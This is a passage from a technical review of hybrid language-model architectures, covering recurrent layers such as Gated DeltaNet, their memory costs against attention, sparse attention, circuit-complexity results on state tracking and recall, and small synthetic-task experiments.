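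| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix | Linear attention plus one decay factor, which also encodes order |
| Mamba-3 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \lambda_t\Delta_t v_t k_t^\top + (1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t\alpha_t v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^\top$ | Matrix of complex numbers | As Mamba-2, plus rotations like those of rotary embedding |
| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix | Linear attention plus overwriting, which attention never does |
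| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix | As DeltaNet, plus one decay factor per head |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_t = S_{t-1}D_t(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix | As DeltaNet, plus one decay factor per channel |
| RWKV-7 | $S_t = S_{t-1}(D_t-\kappa_t(\eta_t\odot\kappa_t)^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$ | Matrix, 64 × 64 | Decay per channel, with different keys for erasing and writing |

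## How hybrid models are built

Any recurrent layer in the table can replace attention in a Transformer block. Hybrid models replace attention in some places and keep it in others, to combine the efficiency of recurrence with attention's exact recall.

### Where the two mixers go

Most hybrids interleave whole layers at a fixed ratio. Olmo Hybrid has 32 layers, made up of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer, repeated eight times. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a ratio of about seven Mamba layers to one attention layer in Jamba, an early hybrid. One attention layer in every four or eight can be enough because its output is added to the residual stream, where every later layer can use it. Zamba, another Mamba hybrid, reuses one attention block, with the same weights, at several depths. This saves parameters but not cache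 memory, because the block receives different vectors at each depth and has to store new keys and values each time.

The 3:1 ratio rests largely on precedent and small experiments. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), a hybrid with 9 billion parameters, adopted it after Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear had used it and preliminary tests supported it. Developers normally choose the ratio and the placement of the layers before the main training run, and the trained weights depend on both. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) therefore keeps the layout of released hybrids and only shortens the history that their full-attention layers read.

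A designer can also put both mixers in one layer. In a layer with 32 heads, eight might use attention and 24 a recurrence, with their outputs joined afterward. This gives every layer some direct access to earlier tokens. The cache is no smaller than in the interleaved layout, because 32 layers with eight attention heads each store as much as eight layers with 32 attention heads each.

Both layouts use the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is filler or the answer to a question about earlier text. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, instead describes a model, Oryx, that can switch mixers between tokens. Each Oryx block computes one key and one value per token, appends them to a KV cache, and also writes them into a recurrent state updated by the rule of either Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. It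 then computes the token's output using either softmax attention over the cache or a single read of the state. The two modes share more than 90% of their weights but have separate queries, because shared queries made both modes slightly worse.

To teach the model to switch between recurrent and attention modes, Li and colleagues split each training text into chunks of 128 tokens and randomly assigned each chunk a mode, with about three recurrent chunks for each attention chunk. When they used a single mode for each whole text instead, some models predicted much worse after switching from Mamba-2 to attention.

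The most informative test used models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked for facts from texts of up to 2,000 tokens. Oryx read the first 97.5% of each text in recurrent (Mamba-2) mode and the rest in attention mode. It scored 43.9%, against 42.6% for a Transformer and 30.4% for a pure Mamba-2 model. With the order reversed, it scored 30.5%. The mode that produces the answer therefore matters far more than the mode that read the text. Keys and values computed in recurrent mode were good enough for attention to use, and the loss came from compressing them into the state. On artificial retrieval tests, the recurrent-then-attention order fell short of the Transformer, scoring 85.1% against 94.8%.

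Oryx saves computation but not memory, because a model that may switch to attention at any moment has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens as well as the recurrent state. Li and colleagues suggest using the recurrent mode for long stretches of reasoning and attention for the final answer, but they leave the question of when to switch for future work.

### Position information

Most current Transformers encode position with rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys so that their dot product depends on the distance between their tokens. A recurrent layer doesn't need this signal because its state already reflects the order of the tokens. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers also pass this order information to the attention layers. Two occurrences of the same word leave a recurrent layer as different vectors because the state differs each time, and the next attention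 layer computes its queries and keys from those vectors.

Designers would like to drop RoPE because it ties a model to the text length it trained on. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the way RoPE rotates different parts of each query and key at different speeds. The slowest parts do not complete a full turn within the training length, so a longer text produces angles absent from training. The usual remedy, used by methods such as YaRN, is to slow these rotations until the angles for the longer text fit within the range seen in training. But attention heads that match content over long distances rely on the slow rotations, and changing the speed shifts their attention to the wrong tokens. In a test at up to twice the training length, a model with YaRN did about as well as one given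 text cut to the training length.

A Transformer can in principle do without RoPE, because each token attends only to earlier tokens, and that restriction alone lets the first attention layer infer positions. But it learns more slowly without RoPE. At the start of training all token vectors are nearly alike, so attention spreads almost evenly over the text. Gelberg and colleagues prove that without a position signal, the training updates that would make attention uneven are small.

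DroPE trains a model with RoPE for most of training, then removes RoPE from every layer and continues training at the same text length. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and 2 billion without it, matched the loss of one that kept RoPE for all 16 billion. On texts of twice the training length, in which the model had to find the value stored under one of several keys, the DroPE model succeeded in 41.6% of trials, compared with 0.5% for the RoPE model with YaRN and 36.2% for a model that had never had RoPE. For Llama 2 7B, an older Transformer from Meta, the extra training used 20 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the original amount.

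Gelberg and colleagues applied DroPE, which removes RoPE, to pure Transformers. Merrill and colleagues expected it to suit hybrids even better, because the recurrent layers still supply order information after RoPE is gone. They extended Olmo Hybrid to long texts with DroPE and with YaRN, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of long-text tasks such as retrieval. At 64K tokens the DroPE version scored 85.0 and the YaRN version 76.9, while at 4K they were nearly equal (92.2 and 92.8). The comparison did not include Olmo 3 with DroPE, so it cannot show how much the recurrent layers helped.

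Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 4K tokens. Hybrids without RoPE in their full-attention layers did better on long texts than hybrids with it, both within and beyond the training length. An attention-only model also improved when only some of its attention used RoPE. This suggests that the benefit comes from combining position-sensitive and position-free mixers, and that recurrent layers are one way to provide the position-sensitive part.

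Developers handle position encoding in hybrid models differently. The Olmicro models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and one full-attention layer for every four Gated DeltaNet layers. Ai2 trained them without position encoding, according to its *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026). *ZetaGPT* (2026) describes another small hybrid of this kind. MiniCPM-SALA keeps RoPE in its linear-attention layers and removes it from the others, so that distance does not weaken exact recall.

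*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains why Alibaba's Qwen team kept RoPE in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A version without RoPE was almost indistinguishable in pretraining. After post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, that version was substantially more likely to generate text endlessly, a problem that none of the retrieval tests above would have detected.

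### How much memory a hybrid saves

Many Transformers already save memory with sliding-window attention, which is ordinary softmax attention over only the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the layer's cache stops growing after 4,096 tokens, because each new token's key and value then replace the oldest ones. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because the token at the edge of the window attended to tokens up to 4,095 positions before it in the layer below. A stack of 24 such layers could in principle carry information from 98,280 tokens back, but every layer would have to pick it out and pass it on.

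Olmo 3 uses sliding windows in three quarters of its layers, and these are the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced with Gated DeltaNet. They compare what one layer of each type has to store for a text of 32K (32,768) tokens, at two bytes per number:

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, 32 key-value heads | 2 × 32,768 × 32 × 128 = 268.4 million | 512 MiB |
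| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | 2 × 32,768 × 8 × 128 = 67.1 million | 128 MiB |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 2 × 4,096 × 8 × 128 = 8.4 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | 30 × 96 × 192 = 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB |

Multi-head attention stores separate keys and values for every query head. Grouped-query attention, used in Llama-3-70B, shares each set of keys and values among several query heads. With four query heads per group, the cache for 270 tokens takes up as much memory as a Gated DeltaNet state.

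A 32-layer hybrid at 3:1 has eight attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. With grouped-query attention it stores 8 × 128 + 24 × 1.05, or about 1,049 MiB. The same sum for other layouts, and for a text of about a million tokens (32 times as long), gives:

| 32 layers, grouped-query attention | 32K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 4,096 MiB | 128 GiB |
| 3 sliding-window : 1 full | 1,408 MiB | 32.4 GiB |
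| 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 full | 1,049 MiB | 32.0 GiB |
| 7 Gated DeltaNet : 1 full | 542 MiB | 16.0 GiB |
| 3 Gated DeltaNet : 1 sliding-window | 153 MiB | 0.15 GiB |

The recurrent layers account for only 25 of the 1,049 MiB. The few full-attention layers hold the rest, so the total depends mainly on how many of them there are and how many key-value heads each has. The attention layers in the released Olmo Hybrid have 30 key-value heads each, according to its model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. Each therefore stores 480 MiB at 32K tokens, and the whole model stores about 3.8 GiB, nearly four times the result of the grouped-query calculation.

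At this ratio, replacing sliding windows with recurrent layers saves a quarter of the memory at 32K tokens and about 1% at a million. The stronger reason to prefer recurrent layers is that they can carry information from any distance. Liu and colleagues found that, after training on 4K-token texts, their sliding-window hybrids were better than their recurrent hybrids at handling texts longer than any they had seen, but the recurrent hybrids did better after further training on 32K-token texts. The windows in these experiments covered only 128 tokens.

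The models in the last row of the table have no full attention, and their memory stops growing. Griffin uses this design, with about two recurrent layers for each local-attention layer, and *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists RecurrentGemma and Samba as further examples. These models cannot do exact lookup beyond the local-attention window.

### Sparse attention

The main rival to recurrent layers keeps the whole history and reads only a small part of it for each token. Sparse attention has two stages, a cheap search and an exact read. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe a version that the Chinese company MiniMax built for its M3 model. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and handles each new token as follows:

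1. Two small additional maps turn each token into an index query and an index key, which serve only for searching.
2. The layer takes the dot product of the current index query with the index key of every earlier token.
3. The score of a block is the highest score of any token in it.
4. The layer selects 16 blocks. One place always goes to the block that contains the current token, and the others go to the highest-scoring blocks.
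5. Ordinary softmax attention runs over the tokens in those blocks, with their full keys and values.

Suppose a text has eight tokens in four blocks of two, and the layer may read two blocks. The index scores are 0.2 and 0.9 in block 1, 3.1 and 0.1 in block 2, and 1.0 and 1.2 in block 3. The current token is in block 4. Each block's score is its highest index score, which gives 0.9, 3.1 and 1.2, so the layer reads blocks 2 and 4 and computes exact attention over their four tokens. Every other token gets a weight of zero, however well its full key would have matched the query.

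The exact read covers at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is, or 0.2% of a million-token text. The search still compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows quadratically with text length. Each comparison takes much less computation, though, because the search uses one index query for each group of heads and has no values to add up. At a million tokens, the two stages together take 28.4 times less computation than grouped-query attention. Qwen Sparse Attention also shortens the search by averaging the index keys of neighbouring tokens into one key per block before comparing, so blocks of *r* tokens need only 1/*r* as many comparisons. An average can hide one important token among unimportant ones, so the Qwen team trains the index to predict the strongest attention weight in each block.

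The index either selects a block or skips it, so the next-token loss provides no gradient for adjusting its scores. Lai and colleagues therefore add a loss that pulls the scores towards the exact attention weights. For the first few iterations the layer runs full attention, so the index can learn from all the tokens. After that, the loss covers only tokens in the selected blocks, so a block the index wrongly skips produces no direct correction.

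The model in *HySparse2* (2026) avoids a separate index by keeping a few full-attention layers and using their exact attention scores to select the tokens that later sparse layers read.

### What each approach loses

Sparse attention does not shrink the KV cache, because any block may be needed later. The MiniCPM team calls this "sparse computation, dense storage".

In return, a sparse layer keeps the whole history, so if the index misses the right block for one token, the next token, another group of heads or a later layer can still find it. A recurrent layer cannot recover what it has discarded, and it has to choose what to keep before the question arrives. But every token affects its state, so it can build up a result from a very large number of tokens, such as a running count. A sparse layer that reads 2,048 tokens at a time can't do this in one step when 10,000 tokens are relevant.

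### Hybrids without full attention

Because sparse and linear attention fail in different ways, some developers combine them and leave out full attention. A quarter of the layers in MiniCPM-SALA use a sparse attention called InfLLM-V2, and the rest use Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. On one graphics card, the model ran up to 3.5 times as fast as the Transformer Qwen3-8B on texts of 256K tokens. It could also process a million tokens, a length at which Qwen3-8B ran out of memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is much larger, with 125 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion for each token. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of Qwen Sparse Attention.

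In these models, the recurrent layers reduce memory and the sparse layers reduce computation. The sparse layers need as large a cache as full attention, so the 3:1 row in the memory table applies to these models unchanged.

Both models nevertheless started training with full attention. MiniCPM-SALA began as a Transformer trained on 7 trillion tokens, and its developers switched on sparse attention only when they lengthened the training texts to 32K tokens and beyond. The Qwen team used full attention in every fourth layer until continued pretraining on texts of 256K tokens. It then spent 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, training the index to reproduce those layers' attention weights before switching to sparse attention.

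## What each architecture can represent in theory

Designers of hybrids assume that attention is good at looking things up and recurrence is good at keeping track of changes. Theorists have proved part of this by studying expressivity, meaning which problems a model with a fixed number of layers can solve on texts of any length. These problems differ between Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, although the results on tracking depend on a conjecture about circuits.

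### Two classes of circuits

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how long the computation takes when all gates work in parallel. A longer input needs a larger circuit, so theorists study how size and depth grow with the input length *n*.

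TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size (*n*² or *n*³, for example, where *n* is the input length) can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least *k* of them are 1. Circuits for NC¹ use only two-input gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of *n*, so doubling the input length adds a constant amount of depth. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

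Threshold gates make TC⁰ good at counting. Suppose a light is initially off, and four bits record whether someone flipped the switch at each of four moments. The light ends up on if the number of flips is odd. Four threshold gates test whether there were at least one, two, three and four flips. A final gate receives the first and third outputs unchanged and the second and fourth inverted, and it outputs 1 if at least three of these are 1. Three flips produce the outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, so the final gate receives 1, 0, 1, 1 and outputs 1, which means the light is on. Two flips produce 1, 1, 0, 0, so it receives 1, 0, 0, 1 and outputs 0, which means the light is off. For a million moments, the circuit needs more gates but no more depth.

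Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, but the Olmo Hybrid paper (Merrill et al., April 2026) still listed this as an unproved conjecture. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and does not decide whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

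### Why Transformers stay in TC⁰

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a circuit in TC⁰ can simulate any Transformer with a fixed number of layers. They assume that the vector for each token has at most *c* × log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant and *n* is the length of the text. That is enough to record a token's position but not the whole text.

The assumption turns every small computation into a table lookup. An input of *c* × log *n* bits has only *n*^*c* possible values, so a circuit can have one gate for each value and read off the stored answer, at a depth of 3. With 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, the table has about a million entries. The circuit then handles a layer as follows:

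1. For every pair of tokens, a lookup gives the unnormalised attention weight.
2. Threshold gates add up these weights for each token. They can add *n* short numbers at constant depth.
3. A lookup divides each weight by the sum and multiplies it by the value.
4. Threshold gates add up the weighted values.
5. A lookup combines the results of all heads with the token's old vector, which also covers the feed-forward layer.

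Each layer performs three lookups and two additions, so its depth does not depend on the text length. The number of layers is also fixed, which makes the depth of the whole circuit constant.

The proof hardly uses the details of softmax attention, and any other way of scoring pairs of tokens would give the same result. It depends on each layer handling all tokens at once and on the model not getting deeper as the text gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggest that any architecture as parallel as the Transformer will have similar limits, and call this the parallelism tradeoff. They add that such limits could help learning by ruling out some solutions, but have no evidence for this.

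### Five objects and a series of swaps

One problem is to read a long series of swaps among five cups ("swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5") and work out where one cup ended up. The order of the swaps can change the result, so counting them is not enough. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is NC¹-complete, meaning that a simple translation turns any other problem in NC¹ into an instance of it.

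His proof represents logical formulas as rearrangements of the cups. It computes "*x* and *y*" with two rearrangements, *P* and *Q*. The procedure performs *P* if *x* is true, then *Q* if *y* is true, then undoes *P* if *x* is true and undoes *Q* if *y* is true. If either statement is false, the remaining steps cancel and every cup returns to its place. If both are true, some cups end up elsewhere, provided that the order of *P* and *Q* matters. The final arrangement shows whether "*x* and *y*" is true. With five cups, a suitable choice of *P* and *Q* produces a rearrangement of the same kind, so the procedure also works for formulas inside formulas. Each level multiplies the number of steps by four, so a formula with log *n* levels takes about *n*² steps. With four cups or fewer, the order of the resulting rearrangements eventually stops mattering, and the procedure fails.

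If a Transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. If, as conjectured, it does not, no such Transformer exists.

Ordinary tasks can contain the same problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the examples of program variables that exchange values and stories in which people trade objects. They also describe a sequence of 12 chess moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, so the record of a long game can encode any series of swaps. Their proof assumes that moves are written as a starting square and a target square. Standard chess notation also includes the piece, which may make tracking easier.

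### Which recurrent layers can track swaps

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰, like Transformers, even though recurrent layers seem well suited to this problem because they update their state one token at a time. The state is a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by the product of all transition matrices (the matrices that multiply the old state) since that input. In S4 the transition matrix is always the same, so the product is a power of one matrix, which constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. In Mamba the matrices change with each token but are diagonal, so the product splits into separate products of single numbers, which these circuits can also compute. The same argument covers linear attention and Mamba-2.

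Products of general matrices are harder, because their order matters. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that one recurrent layer can track any system with finitely many states if each token determines a full transition matrix. Such a layer still trains in parallel by combining updates in pairs, as other recurrent layers do. A full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation, but DeltaNet's erase step gives a non-diagonal matrix that takes less.

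The original DeltaNet still fails on the light switch, a much easier problem than the cups. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear recurrent model of any fixed depth can solve this problem at every length only if some layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the state along some direction. If someone flips the switch at every step, the layer applies the same update repeatedly. When all eigenvalues are zero or positive, the state either settles or keeps growing in one direction. With finite precision it eventually stops changing, but the light keeps going on and off. With a negative eigenvalue, a single number is enough to track the light, because each flip can turn *h* into 1 − *h*, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1.

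The doubled β in Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet provides negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with the key *k* = (1, −1)/√2, which has length one. With β = 1 and no decay, the erase step without and with the doubling is

$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

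The first matrix turns the state (3, 7) into (5, 5). This replaces both values with their average, and no later step can recover the originals. The second matrix swaps the values, giving (7, 3). The vector (1, −1) is an eigenvector of both matrices, with eigenvalue 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

The same method works for the cups. A head stores the numbers 1 to 5 in five channels, and the token "swap 2 and 4" produces a key with 1/√2 in channel 2, −1/√2 in channel 4 and zeros elsewhere. The state (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) becomes (1, 4, 3, 2, 5). One layer can therefore track any series of swaps, which no fixed-depth Transformer can do if the conjecture holds.

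In a real layer the swap is slightly imperfect, because β only approaches 1. With β = 0.9995 the eigenvalue is −0.999, and the difference between the two values shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1,000 swaps. The decay factor α shrinks the whole state further.

Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear omit the doubling, so all eigenvalues in their recurrent layers are zero or positive. The theorem of Grazzi and colleagues therefore applies to those layers, although both models also contain attention.

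### Rotations in Complex KDA

A swap is a reflection, so doing it twice restores the original state. Counting in threes or fours requires a rotation. Gated DeltaNet cannot rotate the state in one step, because its single decay factor only rescales the reflection. Complex KDA can rotate it in one step by combining two reflections in different directions, which produces a rotation by twice the angle between them. Siems and colleagues get one reflection from the erase step with β = 2 and the other from a decay rate of −1 in some channels.

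With decay rates of −1 and 1 and the key (1, 1)/√2, a two-channel state can count modulo 4. The decay turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0), and the erase step turns that into (0, 1), a rotation by 90 degrees. Further tokens of the same kind give (−1, 0), (0, −1) and then (1, 0) again. Mamba-3 also rotates its state, but always within the same fixed pairs of numbers, so the order of its rotations makes no difference. A single Mamba-3 layer can therefore count in cycles but cannot track rearrangements whose order matters. Complex KDA can choose a different key for each token, and then the order does matter.

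These rotations reduce the number of layers needed. Siems and colleagues proved that one layer of Complex KDA can track the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, even if a single token can specify any of them. This problem is already NC¹-complete. One layer cannot track all 120 rearrangements in the same way, regardless of the number of heads, if no update enlarges the state and each head reaches only finitely many states. Three layers are enough for every problem of this type, while the best known construction for Gated DeltaNet takes four. Gated DeltaNet's one-layer solution works only if each token specifies one swap, because a token that moves all five objects around in a circle is equivalent to four swaps.

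### Why a fixed-size state limits recall

The limit on recall can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a model with a state of *b* bits reads a list of *n* bits and then a question that asks for one of them. There are 2^*n* possible lists but only 2^*b* possible states, so if *b* is smaller than *n*, two different lists must lead to the same state. These lists differ in at least one position, and when the question asks about that position, the model gives the same answer for both lists, which is wrong for one of them.

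Attention avoids the problem because the KV cache grows with the list. One head can use the requested position as the query and each bit's position as its key.

This limit is far off for a real model. The state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid takes up 1.05 MiB, or 8.8 million bits, and a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Counting alone would therefore allow one layer to remember about 520,000 tokens, 16 times the length of a 32,768-token text, and the model has 24 such layers.

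Interference between keys, which Schlag and colleagues pointed out, becomes a limit much earlier. With 96 entries per key, a head can keep at most 96 associations fully separate. Even if all 30 heads stored different items, the layer could keep at most 2,880 separate, less than a tenth of the tokens in the text.

Beyond that point, new writes damage old ones. Suppose keys point in random directions and each write fully erases the value previously stored under its own key, as in DeltaNet with β = 1. Each new key overlaps slightly with every old one, so each write removes on average 1/96 of the value stored under an old key. About 37% of the old value remains after 96 further writes, and about 0.5% after 500. A trained layer can preserve more by setting β close to zero for unimportant tokens. Small trained models start to make recall errors long before their state runs out of bits.

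### Problems that need both abilities

Merrill and colleagues asked whether a hybrid can do more than either of its two kinds of layer can alone. Their test problem, state-based recall, consists of a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The model has to report the bit at the position that one variable holds at the end. Suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, with positions numbered from 0, and three of the variables are *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. After *a* and *b* swap, and then *a* and *c*, variable *a* holds 2, so the answer is the bit at position 2, which is 1. Programs that look up list entries by a changing index pose the same problem.

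A hybrid can solve this task with one recurrent block and one attention block, in either order. If the recurrent block comes first, it tracks the swaps to find the final position, and attention then looks up the bit there. If attention comes first, it looks up the bits for all five variables, and the recurrent block then swaps the bits instead of the positions. The second construction needs a less compact encoding of the positions, and its attention must spread its weight evenly over the best-matching tokens and give none to the rest.

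Neither kind of layer alone is enough for state-based recall. A Transformer that solved it could also solve the cup problem, by using a list with a single 1 in it and checking whether a variable ends up pointing there. A recurrent model that solved it could also solve plain recall, because the series of swaps may be empty. The proof for Transformers needs the conjecture, while the proof for recurrent models needs only the counting argument and a state that grows more slowly than the list. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether switching between the two kinds of layer more than once adds any ability.

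In their second theorem, Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹ when given padding, which consists of blank tokens after the input. Padding gives the model more positions at which to work. Without it, a model that reads *n* tokens has only *n* positions, while a circuit in TC⁰ or NC¹ may have *n*³ gates or more. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that padded Transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The proof for hybrids uses Barrington's result. Attention layers translate the input into a series of swaps, one at each blank token, and Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues carry out the swaps.

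As a consequence, a padded hybrid can evaluate all formulas such as "(true or false) and true", whatever their length and nesting. A Transformer cannot if the conjecture holds, and a recurrent model cannot because its state is too small. Padding with *n*³ blank tokens would mean adding a billion to a 1,000-token input, so this result shows only what is possible in principle. Nobody knows whether hybrids can evaluate such formulas without padding.

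The table shows which problems models of fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. An asterisk marks answers that depend on the conjecture, and "negative GDN" stands for Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues.

| Problem | Transformer | S4 and Mamba | Negative GDN | Attention and negative GDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from a list | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Swaps over five objects | No* | No* | Yes | Yes |
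| State-based recall | No* | No | No | Yes |
| Nested formulas, with padding | No* | No | No | Yes |

### Memory and repeated lookups

In practice, an architecture must also solve a problem with reasonable memory. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the answer depends on a passage of moderate length and on a small control value that may appear much further back. In one task, selective copying, the model must find the most recent number in the text and copy the token that many places back. For a broad family of such tasks, the paper proves that the state of a pure state-space model must grow in proportion to the length of the passage. A Transformer with sliding windows needs window lengths that add up to at least the distance to the control value.

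A hybrid can solve selective copying with memory that grows more slowly than the text. The recurrent layer carries the most recent number forward, which takes very little state, and attention over a short window uses that number to find the right token. A Transformer with full attention can also solve the task, but it must keep its whole cache. The result therefore supports hybrids that combine recurrence with local attention, such as Griffin, because they need less memory.

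Other problems need several lookups in a row. To find the birthplace of someone's father, a model must first look up the father, then his birthplace. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, examined a hybrid block with one full-attention layer and any number of recurrent layers. The input is two tables with *n* entries each, followed by a question that requires an entry from the second table and then the matching entry from the first. They define the block's capacity as the number of bits per number, times the width of its vectors and states, times one more than the number of recurrent layers after attention. The block can answer every question only if this capacity grows at least in proportion to √*n*.

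Their proof compares the block to a game with three players, each of whom lacks one part of the input. If a small block could compute the answer, the players could simulate it by sending each other a few short messages. Viola and Wigderson proved in 2009 that the messages must contain at least about √*n* bits.

The bound is weak at practical sizes. A block with three recurrent layers after attention and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits has a capacity of at least 262,144. Ignoring constant factors, √*n* exceeds this only when the tables have more than about 69 billion entries. The true requirement may be higher, which Eitan and colleagues leave as an open question.

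They also propose multi-hop retrieval as a remedy. The full-attention layer records which earlier tokens each token attends to most. Later layers may read those tokens, then the tokens that those attended to, and so on, all from the existing KV cache. With *m* hops, a single block of constant width can answer questions that need *m* lookups in a row, but questions that need one more lookup again require capacity that grows with *n*. Reading more tokens in a single hop, as in HySparse2, does not remove this limit.

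The advantage of hybrids over Transformers is also more limited when a task needs repeated lookups. The theorems on state-based recall and padding allow a hybrid to have as many attention layers as it needs, but a real hybrid usually replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones. A 32-layer Transformer can perform an exact lookup over the whole text in every layer, while a 32-layer hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer can do so in eight.

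### How far the theorems reach

The bounds on Transformers apply to texts of unlimited length. For limited lengths, a Transformer can combine swaps in pairs. In the first layer, each token looks up the one before it and merges the two rearrangements into one, which takes a table of 120 × 120 entries. Each token looks two places back in the second layer, four in the third, and so on. This takes 10 layers for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million, so the theorems do not rule out a 32-layer model that tracks swaps in any text it is likely to be given. Training may still fail to find this solution.

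The proofs also assume that numbers can gain bits as the text grows, whereas real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16. Fixed precision only makes a model weaker, so the impossibility results still hold. But the constructions that show what a model can do may fail, for example because 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 positions.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the theorems would no longer separate Transformers from recurrent layers on the cup problem, but the recall limit would still hold.

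These results all concern the hardest inputs and don't show how often such inputs occur in ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues argue that greater expressivity also improves performance on unrelated text, but that argument needs evidence from large training runs. Siems and colleagues also found that a model can fail to learn a solution it can represent. They could not train one layer of Complex KDA on the 60 rearrangements from random starting weights, but a smaller model learned the task when they started training close to a solution they had constructed by hand.

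The theorems also assume that the model answers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own output. A Transformer that writes down the position of all five cups after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time, which is easy at any length. Writing the positions takes about 5,000 tokens for 1,000 swaps. Writing does not help a recurrent model with recall in the same way, because if two texts have left it in the same state, it will write the same notes about both.

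## Small models trained on artificial tasks

An architecture may be able to represent a solution that training does not find. To see what training does find, researchers train small networks on artificial tasks, in which a program generates the data from a known rule. They can set the length and difficulty exactly, check every answer, and compare networks that differ only in their token mixer. Some experiments measure abilities, such as recalling an item or following a series of swaps. Others use training data that fit several rules and test which rule the network applies to new data. The network's tendency to learn one rule rather than another is its inductive bias in the narrow sense.

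### Recall, tracking and both together

For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues designed tasks based on their theorems. They wrote each task as a few lines of Python ending in the answer, and trained networks to predict the next token. In the recall task, the code lists some bits and the network must return the one at a given position. In the state-tracking task, five variables start with the values 0 to 4, a series of lines reassigns them, and the answer is the final value of one variable. State-based recall combines the two, with variables that hold positions in the list of bits. Guessing gives about 20% accuracy on state tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

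All the networks had four layers and token vectors of 256 numbers. The Transformer used only full attention, the recurrent network used only Gated DeltaNet (GDN), and the hybrid had three GDN layers followed by one attention layer. Merrill and colleagues also trained versions without negative eigenvalues, whose GDN layers cannot swap two stored values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In state-based recall, the length is both the number of swaps and the number of bits.

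| Task and length | Transformer | GDN | Hybrid | GDN, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 4 updates | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking, 32 updates | 23 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| Tracking, 128 updates | 23 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 36 |
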